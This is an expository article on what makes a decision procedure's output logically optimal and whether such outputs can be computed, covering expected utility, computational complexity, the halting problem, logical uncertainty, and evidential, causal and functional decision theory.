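# Logically optimal outputs for AI decision procedures, and whether they can be computed

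## Agents, decision procedures and the cost of computing

A decision procedure is a rule or program that takes in observations and returns an action. Thermostats, chess computers, route planners and nurses working through a triage checklist all use one. A procedure's logically optimal output is the action that the evidence, the goals and a rule of choice together imply is best, whether or not anyone can compute it. The procedure may return a different action. The term "logically optimal output" is not standard, but the idea appears throughout decision theory (the study of rational choice), artificial intelligence and theoretical computer science.

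Chess illustrates the last clause of the definition. The rules logically determine, for every position, which moves keep the best result that a player can force. For most positions, working out which moves those are would take far more computation than any computer could perform.

### Agent functions and agent programs

An agent, in this literature, is anything that receives observations and returns actions. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), describe an agent from the outside by its agent function, the abstract mapping from everything observed so far to the action taken at each moment:

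$$f: \mathbf{O}^t \to \mathbf{A}$$

Here **O**ᵗ is the set of possible observation histories up to a time *t*, and **A** is the set of available actions. The agent program is the code inside the agent that runs on a particular machine and produces that function.

A thermostat switches the heating on below 19 degrees, switches it off above 21, and otherwise leaves it alone. At 20 degrees, the heating should be on if the room is warming up from 18 and off if it is cooling down from 22, so the agent function has to take in the whole history of readings, not just the latest one. Two programs could run this thermostat. One stores only whether the heating is on and updates that with each reading. The other stores every reading and works through the entire log each time a new one arrives. For a long time the occupants would notice no difference, but eventually the log grows so long that the second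 program is still processing it when the next reading arrives. The two programs therefore have different agent functions, which agree on short histories but differ on long ones.

Russell and Subramanian build this kind of delay into their definitions. The agent function records what the agent does at every instant, and doing nothing while it calculates counts as an action. This lets them distinguish computable functions from feasible ones. A function is computable if some program eventually returns its outputs. Far fewer functions are feasible on a given machine, which requires that some program for that machine return each output at the moment it is due.

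A policy is a plan that specifies what to do after every possible history of observations. Mathematically it is the same kind of mapping as an agent function, but people tend to use the word "policy" when they are comparing plans and have not yet picked one. A chess player who has prepared replies to the four most likely openings does not have a policy, because a policy needs a reply to every opening and to everything that could come after it. Even a simple agent can have a huge number of policies. An agent that sees one of two readings and takes one of two actions at each of ten moments can meet 2,046 different histories, so it has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible policies, a number with 616 digits.

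### Expected utility

To compare actions, an agent needs a measure of how good their outcomes are. Utility is a number that represents how well an outcome meets the agent's goals. Since actions rarely have certain outcomes, decision theorists use expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \text{ if } a)\, U(o)$$

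A courier has to choose between a motorway and a back road. The motorway takes 30 minutes if it is clear, which has a probability of 0.8, and 80 minutes if there is a jam. The back road always takes 45 minutes. If utility is minus the travel time in minutes, the motorway's expected utility is 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−80) = −40 and the back road's is −45, so the courier should take the motorway. If a traffic report then raises the probability of a jam to 0.4, the motorway's expected utility falls to −50 and the back road becomes the better choice. A different goal can also change the choice, even with the original evidence. Suppose the probability of a jam is still 0.2 but the parcel must arrive within 50 minutes, with utility 1 for arriving in time and 0 for arriving late. The motorway's expected utility is then 0.8 and the back road's is 1, so the courier should take the back road even though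 it is slower on average.

The same averaging works for whole agent functions. Russell and Subramanian let *p*(*E*) be the probability that the agent faces environment *E*, let *V*(*f*, *E*) be the utility of the history that function *f* produces there, and define the function's value as the weighted sum:

$$V(f, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, V(f, E)$$

A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest value. This definition does not refer to any machine that would have to compute the function. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer playing tournament chess against grandmasters. A program could be written to search the game to its end and pick the best move, but they write that it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time. *Computational Limits*, a section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, notes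 that there is little use in taking ten minutes to work out what would have been best ten minutes ago. Russell and Subramanian's remedy is bounded optimality, which a program has if it is the best that a given machine can run in a given set of environments.

### Running time

An algorithm is a step-by-step method that a computer can follow. Its running time is the number of basic steps it takes, expressed as a function of the problem's size, *n*. Computer scientists usually measure the worst case, which is the input of each size that takes the most steps. The growth rate of the running time matters most. A polynomial-time algorithm has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. In exponential time, each additional item in the input multiplies the number of steps.

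Kristjan Port, a technology commentator on Estonian radio, gives an everyday example of the second kind in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi* (2026). A host is drawing up a guest list, but Uncle Eduard will come only if Oskar stays away, Sofia will come only if Valter does, and so on. Each name is either on the list or off it, so ten names allow over a thousand lists, and 266 names allow more lists than there are atoms in the known universe. The table shows how long a computer checking a billion lists a second would take to try them all, with *n*² alongside for comparison.

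| Guests (*n*) | *n*² | 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a microsecond |
| 30 | 900 | 1.1 billion | a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 | 3,600 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only 70 guests instead of 60 in the same 37 years, because adding ten names multiplies the number of lists by 1,024. For a method that takes *n*² steps, the same speedup would allow a party about 32 times as large.

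The table describes the crudest method, though. A sensible host who noticed that Eduard and Oskar cannot both come would rule out thousands of lists at once. Whether some clever method always avoids the explosion is a separate question, and computer scientists sort problems into classes according to what they know about it.

### Easy, hard and impossible problems

The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP contains those whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The guest list problem is in NP because a computer can quickly check a finished list, even though finding one that satisfies everyone may be hard. Everything in P is also in NP. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP.

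PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Many questions about planning against an opponent are in PSPACE, such as whether the first player can force a win in a game that ends within a limited number of moves, since a good plan must include a response to every move the opponent might make. EXP contains the questions answerable in exponential time, where the exponent may itself be a polynomial in *n*. Chess generalised to an *n* × *n* board is among the hardest problems in EXP. Each of the four classes contains the one before it, and mathematicians proved in the 1960s that P and EXP differ. It follows, without any unproven assumption, that the hardest problems in EXP have no polynomial-time algorithm.

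Other problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program *H* always got this right. Then one could write a second program that takes a piece of code and uses *H* to predict whether that code halts when run on itself. The second program loops forever if *H* predicts a halt, and halts if *H* predicts a loop. When run on its own code, it does the opposite of what *H* predicts, so no *H* that is always right can exist.

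*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of how AI researchers use the idea of rationality, cites the halting problem as one reason to think perfect rationality is a futile goal. The halting problem doesn't support so general a conclusion. The theorem rules out a single program that can correctly tell whether any given program halts, but many agents, such as thermostats and chess computers, never have to answer that question. Chess has finitely many positions, so perfect play is computable in principle but would take too long.

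Particular instances of an NP-hard problem can still be solved. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, 855,597 units long on a mathematical map. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes how researchers had shown by June that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units. It took them until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, to close the remaining gap of 69 units and prove that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest. For fourteen months they had the optimal tour but could not know it was optimal, because finding a tour does not rule out a shorter one.

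### What rests on P ≠ NP

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so many results of the form "this problem has no fast algorithm" are conditional. They show that a fast algorithm would make P equal to NP, which researchers take as a reason to stop looking for one. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that the field lacks the tools to prove strong limits outright and relies on assumptions instead. Fortnow also expected some much stronger assumptions to survive for the near future.

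A decade later one family of them fell. The exponential time hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a version of the guest-list problem in which each condition involves three names, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of names. In October 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it, surprising some people who had built careers on it, as they told AFP in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The result doesn't disprove P ≠ NP, because some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. For instance, 2 to the power √*n* eventually outgrows every polynomial but still falls far behind 2ⁿ. The result also does little to help solve real problems. According to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the new algorithm will never beat the solvers already in use.

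The next month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a result that points the other way, VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about computations that use only addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes the P versus NP question as still far out of reach, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, and in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) he raised it to 96%.

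Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026. On 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow repeated his long-held views that P ≠ NP and that he would probably not live to see it proved. A day later, reports appeared of a further step in an OpenAI paper on multiplying matrices. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* (2026) describes the result, a proof that checking a list of *n* items for duplicates takes a circuit of at least *n*(log *n*)ᵃ logic gates, for some positive constant *a*. Earlier bounds of this kind had grown only in proportion to *n*. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, one of the researchers who noticed the proof, told New Scientist that the chance of settling P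 versus NP might have gone from 1% to 5%. The new bound grows only slightly faster than *n*, and a proof of P ≠ NP along these lines would need one that grows faster than every polynomial.

Settling whether P equals NP might change little for an agent with a decision to make. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that P ≠ NP could hold while existing software works well on the cases people care about. This is rightly more careful than Quanta Magazine (2023), which wrote that if P ≠ NP, many problems solvable in principle will stay out of reach in practice forever. "Intractable" means that no method stays fast on every case as problems grow, but a particular case may still be solvable, as the Swedish tour showed.

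For any decision procedure, we can ask what its logically optimal output is and whether a real machine can find that output before the action is due. The courier can answer both questions with pencil and paper. In chess, the rules determine the optimal output, but a real machine usually can't find it in time. Chess is unusual in having fixed rules and a clear goal. In most other decisions, someone has to specify which evidence counts, what the goals are and which rule of choice applies before there is a best action to find.

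## What makes an output logically optimal

Five things together determine the logically optimal output of a decision: the available options, the evidence, the probabilities of the possible outcomes, their utilities, and a rule of choice. Write *A* for the set of options, *e* for the evidence, *P* for the probabilities, *U* for the utilities and *R* for the rule. The logically optimal outputs are then the options that the rule selects:

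$$\mathrm{Opt} = R\big(A,\; P(\cdot \mid e),\; U\big)$$

Here *P*(· | *e*) stands for the probabilities once the agent has taken the evidence fully into account. If the rule is to maximise expected utility, the set contains every option that no other option improves on:

$$\mathrm{Opt} = \{a \in A : EU(a) \ge EU(b) \text{ for every } b \in A\}$$

The list omits facts of logic and mathematics because they are the same in every decision. The definition assumes all of them, including those that nobody has proved.

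A change to any of the five can change the answer. Both new evidence and a new goal changed it for the courier choosing between the motorway (30 minutes if clear, 80 in a jam) and the back road (always 45). Different starting probabilities can change it too. Suppose a navigation app shows a warning on 80% of days with a jam and on 30% of clear days. On seeing the warning, a courier who started with a 0.2 probability of a jam should raise it to 0.4, and one who started with 0.1 should raise it to about 0.23. The motorway is faster on average only when the probability is below 0.3, so the first courier should switch to the back road and the second should stay on the motorway.

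We can see the effect of the rule by adding a tunnel that takes 5 minutes in clear traffic and 90 in a jam, and resetting the probability of a jam to 0.2. The regret in the last column is how many minutes slower a route can be than the best route for that day's traffic.

| Route | Clear | Jam | Average time | Longest time | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 35 |
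| Back road | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| Tunnel | 5 | 90 | 22 | 90 | 45 |

A courier who maximises expected utility should take the tunnel. One who wants the best worst case should take the back road, and one who wants to minimise the greatest possible regret should take the motorway. Before the tunnel opened, the regret-minimising courier should have taken the back road, because its greatest regret was only 15 minutes. Opening the tunnel changes this courier's choice, even though the courier never uses it.

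Auster and Che (2025), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, studied a decision-maker who chooses how many options to inspect, and in what order, before taking one or walking away. They found that under this rule, which minimises the greatest regret, adding options often makes walking away more likely, because the decision-maker fears searching the wrong ones.

Logic alone cannot determine which decision rule to use, so an output is optimal only relative to a rule. Economists have traditionally used such rules to explain behaviour, and *Hard choices* (Paris School of Economics, 2024) argues that judging whether a rule is defensible takes philosophy. The examples below use expected utility, the usual rule.

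### Hindsight, belief and time

If the tunnel is closed again, the motorway is logically optimal, because it takes 40 minutes on average and the back road takes 45. On one day in five, a jam makes the motorway 35 minutes slower than the back road. The motorway is still the optimal choice on those days, because it follows from what the courier knew when choosing. The best action in hindsight depends on facts the courier learns only later.

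Now suppose the courier makes an arithmetic mistake and gets an average of 50 minutes for the motorway. The courier will believe that the back road is best, but the courier's own figures still imply the motorway. The definition takes account of an agent's beliefs about traffic, through the probabilities, but not its belief about which action is best.

An agent can also run out of time. Suppose the courier's phone has just received readings from ten thousand road sensors, which together imply a 0.4 probability of a jam. Working this out would take ten minutes, and the junction is thirty seconds away. The back road is logically optimal because the readings are part of the evidence, but the courier only has time to use the normal figure of 0.2 and take the motorway. Without the readings, the motorway would have been optimal.

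*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) draws the distinction behind this example. People are uncertain about the physical world because they lack data. They can also be uncertain about things that their information already settles, because their ability to reason is limited. This second kind is called logical uncertainty, and it is the only kind in pure mathematics.

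### A bet on a digit of π

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between two options. One pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. The other pays 0.6 for certain. The first option is logically optimal if the digit is 1, and otherwise the second is. Standard Bayesian decision theory, which combines expected utility with probabilities updated on evidence, recommends only calculating the digit and choosing accordingly.

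Nobody is likely to manage that. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, it is unknown whether anyone can guess the *n*th digit better than chance in fewer than about *n* steps. At a billion steps a second, 10¹⁰⁰ steps would take 10⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The bet seems to be worth 0.5 to someone who can't predict the digit better than a coin toss, so taking the 0.6 seems rational, even though there is about an even chance that it isn't the logically optimal choice.

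Suppose the example had a third option that pays 1 if the digit is 0 and nothing if it is 1. One of the two bets is then certain to pay 1, so anyone can quickly see that the sure 0.6 is not logically optimal. But each bet still seems worth only 0.5 to someone who cannot predict the digit, so 0.6 still looks like the sensible choice. An agent can therefore know that an action is not logically optimal and still have good reason to take it.

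MacFie points out that the best output for a single mathematical question is the true answer, so limits on computing matter only across a whole class of questions. In the original bet, for example, one program could always print "take the bet" and another could always print "take the 0.6". One of them returns the logically optimal output almost instantly, though nobody knows which, so it isn't quite right to call the optimal choice uncomputable in practice. Whether optimal outputs are computable depends instead on whether one program can find them for a whole class of decisions.

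Oesterheld and colleagues accept a similar limit on their theory. They write that no theory can determine in practice the odds at which to bet on one particular statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Their criterion of rationality applies to agents that learn over a long series of decisions.

### Logical omniscience

Bayesian decision theory can't be used to advise someone who can't calculate the digit, because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of its beliefs. The assumption comes from the rules of probability, which give every logical or mathematical truth a probability of 1. Giving each value of the digit a probability of 0.5 breaks those rules, because the correct value must have probability 1 and the other 0.

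Leonard Savage, a statistician who had done much to develop the theory, raised the problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). A person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox.

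The same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking described the problem as general in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, since people often know some premises without having drawn a conclusion that follows from them, even outside mathematics. Hacking relaxed the theory so that a person's probabilities have to respect only the logical facts that the person knows. On this view, a probability of 0.5 for each value of the digit is acceptable.

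Other philosophers keep logical omniscience, but only as a requirement on ideally rational agents. The definition of a logically optimal output also assumes logical omniscience. This is compatible with Hacking's theory, which concerns what a limited person may reasonably believe. In the π bet, one can say both that the digit determines which option is optimal and that a person who doesn't know the digit should take the 0.6.

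### Ties and missing optima

A decision may have more than one logically optimal output. The traditional example is Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally good piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Lloyd Strickland, in *God's problem of multiple choice*, describes a robot that follows only logic and gets stuck in the same way. Strickland notes that the ass has a third option, which is to starve. Starving is worse than eating from either pile, so both piles are optimal. To choose between them, a program needs only a tie-break rule, such as always going left.

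A decision may also have no optimal output. This can't happen to an expected-utility maximiser with finitely many options, because a finite list of numbers always has a largest member, but it can happen with infinitely many. *The Number Choosing Game* (casebash, 2016), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a game in which the player names any finite number and receives that much utility. Naming a larger number takes no extra time or effort, so whatever number the player names, a larger one would have been better.

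A game can lack a best choice even when utility is limited. In a variant from *The Number Choosing Game*, the player may name any number below 100. Naming 99.9 beats naming 99, naming 99.99 beats naming 99.9, and so on. But a player who names 99.9 misses out on at most 0.1. Such a choice is ε-optimal, meaning that no other choice beats it by more than a chosen small margin ε. In the original game, where utility is unlimited, no choice is ε-optimal for any ε.

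Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, show that trouble can arise even when each step has a clear answer. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. She will be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many, and she cares more about staying than about eating. Whatever she does with the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1 than leaving it, because one piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, yet taking them all gets her expelled. If she can commit to a complete plan, she should take some finite number of pieces, but no finite number is best. If she has to decide piece by piece, and is sure that no choice influences later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece.

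According to casebash, the number game shows that perfect rationality does not exist in every possible world. A player who names 3 is more rational than one who names 2, and so on without end, so no player is perfectly rational. Several commenters thought the argument proved less. dxu replied that it begs the question by equating rationality with maximising utility in a world without a maximum. Vaniver compared the game to linear programming, a standard type of optimisation problem, where "unbounded" is one of the normal results. A rational agent could recognise that the game has no solution and move on, but the player still has to name a number.

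Suppose God lets you choose to live for any finite number of years, and each extra year is worth as much as the last. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest ranking the choices instead of asking which one is rational. Asking for two years is better than asking for one, and asking for three is better still. casebash agreed that such comparisons make sense, so the remaining dispute is over whether to call anyone in the game perfectly rational.

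Philosophers of religion have argued about a similar case, in which a creator has to pick a world and for every world there is a better one. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1996), in *The Real Problem of No Best World*, imagine a creator called Jove who picks world 777 at random from the acceptable ones. The philosopher William Rowe had replied that a second creator, Thor, who accepts nothing below world 888, would be morally better. The Howard-Snyders ask why Thor stops at 888. If he rejects 887 because 888 is better, he should also reject 888, because 889 is better still. If he has no reason, his cut-off is as arbitrary as Jove's choice. They conclude that a chooser may be unsurpassable even though there are better options than the one it chose. Almeida's *The Unreal Problem of No Best World* goes further and argues that the lack of a best world poses no problem of rational choice for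 ideally rational agents.

Applied to the number game, this would let a player stop at an arbitrary number and still count as perfectly rational. In *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, casebash objects that a player who stopped at 999 would then qualify too, despite giving up an arbitrarily large amount of utility for nothing. The objection is strong in the number game, where a higher number is better by definition and takes no more effort to name. But whether or not the player counts as perfectly rational, the game has no logically optimal output, though its outputs can still be clearly ranked from worse to better.

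### The halting-problem argument

In the number game there is no optimum to find. The halting problem supports a different argument against perfect rationality. Here each decision has an optimum, but no program can find it every time. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A perfectly rational chooser returns a logically optimal output in every decision that has one.
2. For any program and input, there is a decision between two bets. One pays 1 if the program eventually halts, the other pays 1 if it runs forever, and a losing bet pays nothing. The winning bet is the only logically optimal output.
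3. If a perfectly rational chooser were itself a program, anyone could use it to solve the halting problem, by offering it these bets and seeing which it took.
4. No program solves the halting problem.
5. Therefore no program is a perfectly rational chooser.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 4 is a theorem. The argument rules out a single program that returns the optimal output in every possible decision. The optimal output is still well defined, since each pair of bets has a definite winner. The argument also doesn't identify any pair of bets that every program gets wrong. As with the digit of π, some program prints the right answer to any one question, even if nobody can say which program it is.

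A defender of perfectly rational programs can reject premise 1 as too demanding, since many agents, such as thermostats, never face bets of this kind. One can also follow Hacking and require an agent to respect only the logical facts it knows. Losing a bet on a program's behaviour is then not necessarily irrational.

Premise 2 is also open to doubt. Nobody could ever pay out a bet that a program runs forever, because nobody can finish watching it run. If the bet had a deadline, such as a million steps, a chooser could find the answer by running the program for that many steps. This reply works for bets, but goals can also concern things that nobody will ever finish observing. For example, an engineer may want a control system never to freeze.

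The phrase "logically imply" raises another doubt about premise 2. MacFie considers only problems that some algorithm can decide, partly because a mathematical statement may have neither a proof nor a refutation, and a bet on it would then have no defined result. Suppose we similarly call an output logically optimal only if it can be proved best from some fixed set of true axioms. A program could then list all possible proofs until it found one showing that the given program halts or that it doesn't. It would find the optimal output in every halting bet that had one, though it might take an extremely long time, and it would search forever in the other cases. The argument therefore works only with the broader definition used here, on which the facts determine the optimal output whether or not a proof exists.

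One can also keep all the premises and weaken the requirement on the program that computes the output. That program could first answer that the given program runs forever, then change its answer if the given program stops. Its answers would eventually settle on the right one, though nothing would indicate that they had, so the optimal output is limit computable.

Even if the range of decisions is restricted, a single decision can cause problems if it refers to the agent facing it. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with two options. The safe option gives a reward of ½. The risky option gives 1 if the agent's own program, run on this very decision, chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent knows what its program will choose. If that is the safe option, the risky one is worth 1 and is better. If it is the risky option, that option is worth 0 and the safe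 one is better. Either way, the agent should do the opposite of what it knows it will do, so no agent can comply with the standard theory here. Yet an agent that takes the safe ½ doesn't seem to lose anything, because the risky option is worth 1 only if the program chooses the safe one, and so no agent running that program could get the 1.

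## What it would mean for a fixed program to output something else

A chess program ranks moves by working out what would follow from each one, including the moves it will not make. It can do this because the rules of chess cover every legal move. Ranking is harder when the situation contains the program itself, a copy of it, or someone who has read its code. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) poses the problem for a deterministic program, which always returns the same output for the same input, so logic determines what that output is. Ranking the alternatives then requires working out what would happen under a logical counterfactual, which is the supposition that the program returns an output it does not in fact return.

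Expected utility weights each outcome by its probability *if* the agent takes a given action. For a courier choosing between two roads, every reasonable reading of "if" gives the same answer, because the traffic doesn't depend on how the courier thinks. When other parts of the world do depend on how the agent thinks, different readings can lead to different actions. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that goals and the instruction to maximise expected utility do not determine a best action without a specified method for evaluating the alternatives.

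### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

The main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each program chooses once whether to cooperate or defect, and the two cannot communicate. Both have the information that they are identical, and each is designed to maximise only its own payoff.

| Agent's payoff | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
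| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

In evidential decision theory, "if" means "given the news that". Given that the agent cooperates, its copy cooperates too, so cooperating is worth 2. Given that the agent defects, the copy also defects, so defecting is worth only 1 and the agent should cooperate.

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only the effects of its action. The two machines have no causal contact, so the probability *p* that the copy cooperates is the same whatever the agent does. Cooperating is worth 2*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of *p*, so the agent should defect.

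Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), treats the choice as the output of a mathematical function that both machines compute. The agent should cooperate, because it gets 2 if the function returns "cooperate" and both machines cooperate, but only 1 if the function returns "defect" and both defect.

The opponent need not be a perfect copy. Suppose it matches the agent's choice with probability *m*, and the agent reasons as if this would hold whichever choice it made. Cooperating is then worth 2*m* and defecting is worth *m* + 3(1 − *m*) = 3 − 2*m*, so cooperating is better whenever *m* is above ¾. At 90%, a figure Soares and Fallenstein use, the values are 1.8 and 1.2.

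Evidential and functional theory agree here, but evidential theory can't evaluate an action that the agent is certain it won't take. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. An agent that knows it will cooperate gives defecting a probability of 0, so the value of defecting is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code and inputs always has this problem, because it can deduce what it will do.

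Adding a little uncertainty about the agent's own action doesn't reliably help. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would have done, and it then needs a hospital check that costs $1,000. Suppose the agent believes that it nearly always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a cosmic ray had struck, and would be worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900. So the agent takes the $1, which confirms its belief.

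### The case for defecting

Many decision theorists hold that it is rational to defect even against a perfect copy. If the copy has already chosen in another room, nothing the agent does now will change whether it cooperated or defected, and in both cases the agent gets 1 more by defecting. The agent also knows, without asking, that a friend who could see the copy's choice and cared only about the agent's payoff would advise it to defect either way.

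Causal theorists accept that pairs of cooperators end up richer than pairs of defectors, but deny that this shows cooperating is rational. Each cooperator gets 2 because the other one cooperated, and would have got 3 by defecting. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, his published referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that in cases like this it would be better to be irrational. He adds that agents can cooperate without a new decision theory if they care about each other. If each program valued the sum of the two payoffs, cooperating would be worth 3 + *p* and defecting 2 + *p*, so causal theory would recommend cooperating.

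One can also separate the question of what to do from that of what kind of agent to be. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill proposes a "global" causal theory that answers both. On this theory, it can be right to be a cooperator, for example because others can tell what kind of agent one is, even though defecting is the right act.

However, timing matters when a program that follows causal theory can rewrite itself. If the chance comes just before someone copies the program, causal theory recommends becoming a cooperator, because the rewrite would carry over to the copy and the program would get 2 instead of 1. If the chance comes just after, causal theory recommends staying a defector, because the rewrite would not affect the copy. The program's goals are the same at both times. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a serious flaw, but they report that some causal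 theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the argument that defecting is better whatever the copy does. They compare this argument to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum itself remains 7336. They think the agent's action cannot change while the function behind it stays the same. This shows that the argument for defecting relies on a particular view of what to hold fixed, but their own argument that functional agents earn more has the same weakness. Cooperators earn more if one compares whole pairs of copies, but defectors earn more if one holds the other machine's choice fixed.

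The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would leave a visible $1,000 behind. David Lewis argued in 1979 that each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma faces a Newcomb problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) reviews that argument and an objection by José Luis Bermúdez, who holds that a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma by definition knows nothing about the other's choice. The objection is weaker against the version with copies, where each player knows the choices will match.

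### Logical outputs and policies

The three theories differ in one part of a formula. Write *V* for the agent's utility, *x* for what it has observed, *a* for a possible action and *F* for its decision function:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Evidential:}\quad & \arg\max_{a}\; E(V \mid x,\ \text{act}=a)\\
\text{Causal:}\quad & \arg\max_{a}\; E(V \mid x,\ do(\text{act}=a))\\
\text{Functional:}\quad & \arg\max_{a}\; E(V \mid do(F(x)=a))
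\end{aligned}$$

Each line picks the action with the highest expected utility. The *do* operation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It cuts the arrows leading into a variable, sets the variable to a chosen value and recalculates everything downstream. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes a basic condition on this operation, which is that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway must leave everything else as it was. Problems can therefore arise only when one sets the variable to a different value.

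Causal theory applies the operation to the agent's physical action, while functional theory applies it to the logical output, the value of the mathematical function that the agent computes. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other's result. If the sum were something else, both displays would show that instead. Yudkowsky and Soares say both displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on a common function, and painting one green would leave the other pink.

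This distinction separates functional from evidential decision theory. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor finds out the truth and sends a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner won't. Once the letter arrives, paying is good news because it implies that there are no termites, so an evidential agent pays. But whether there are termites doesn't depend on what the homeowner's decision function returns, so a functional agent refuses, as does a causal one. People who would pay get termites just as often as people who would refuse, and they also lose $1,000 whenever they don't have termites.

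In the functional formula, the observation *x* appears inside *F*. The agent works out what its function should return for that observation, including in any simulation that someone else runs. In a related idea that Soares and Fallenstein call policy selection, the agent first finds the best complete plan and then does what that plan prescribes for what it has observed.

Their example is a blackmailer who can release a computer virus. If the virus activates, the blackmailer and the agent each lose $150 million, but the agent can stop it by paying $100 million. The blackmailer predicts the agent perfectly and releases the virus only if the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, causal decision theory recommends paying, since that loses less. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the blackmailer never releases the virus and the agent loses nothing. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed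 in 2009, combines policy selection with logical outputs.

Policy selection can recommend a terrible action in the case at hand. MacAskill imagines two open boxes, of which you must take one. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death. Right is empty and costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases, simulated you and predicted that you would take Right, so she put the bomb in Left. If she had predicted Left, there would be no bomb. Functional decision theory still recommends taking Left. MacAskill objects that someone who knows for certain what each option leads to should take the better one.

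In comments on the critique, the researcher Abram Demski replied that a policy should be judged by its odds before the prediction is made. Someone who would take Left almost certainly pays nothing, while someone who would take Right always pays $100, so Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Demski compares a person who sees the bomb to a gambler who has lost a very good bet. His argument gives a reason to want, before the prediction, to be someone who would take Left, but it doesn't counter MacAskill's principle, which concerns someone who already sees the bomb.

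Dai added that the answer depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, anyone who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made a rare mistake, and updateless theory also recommends Right. If the simulation saw a bomb too, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. Dai accepts that a purely selfish person might then reasonably take Right, and that updateless theory can't represent this kind of selfishness.

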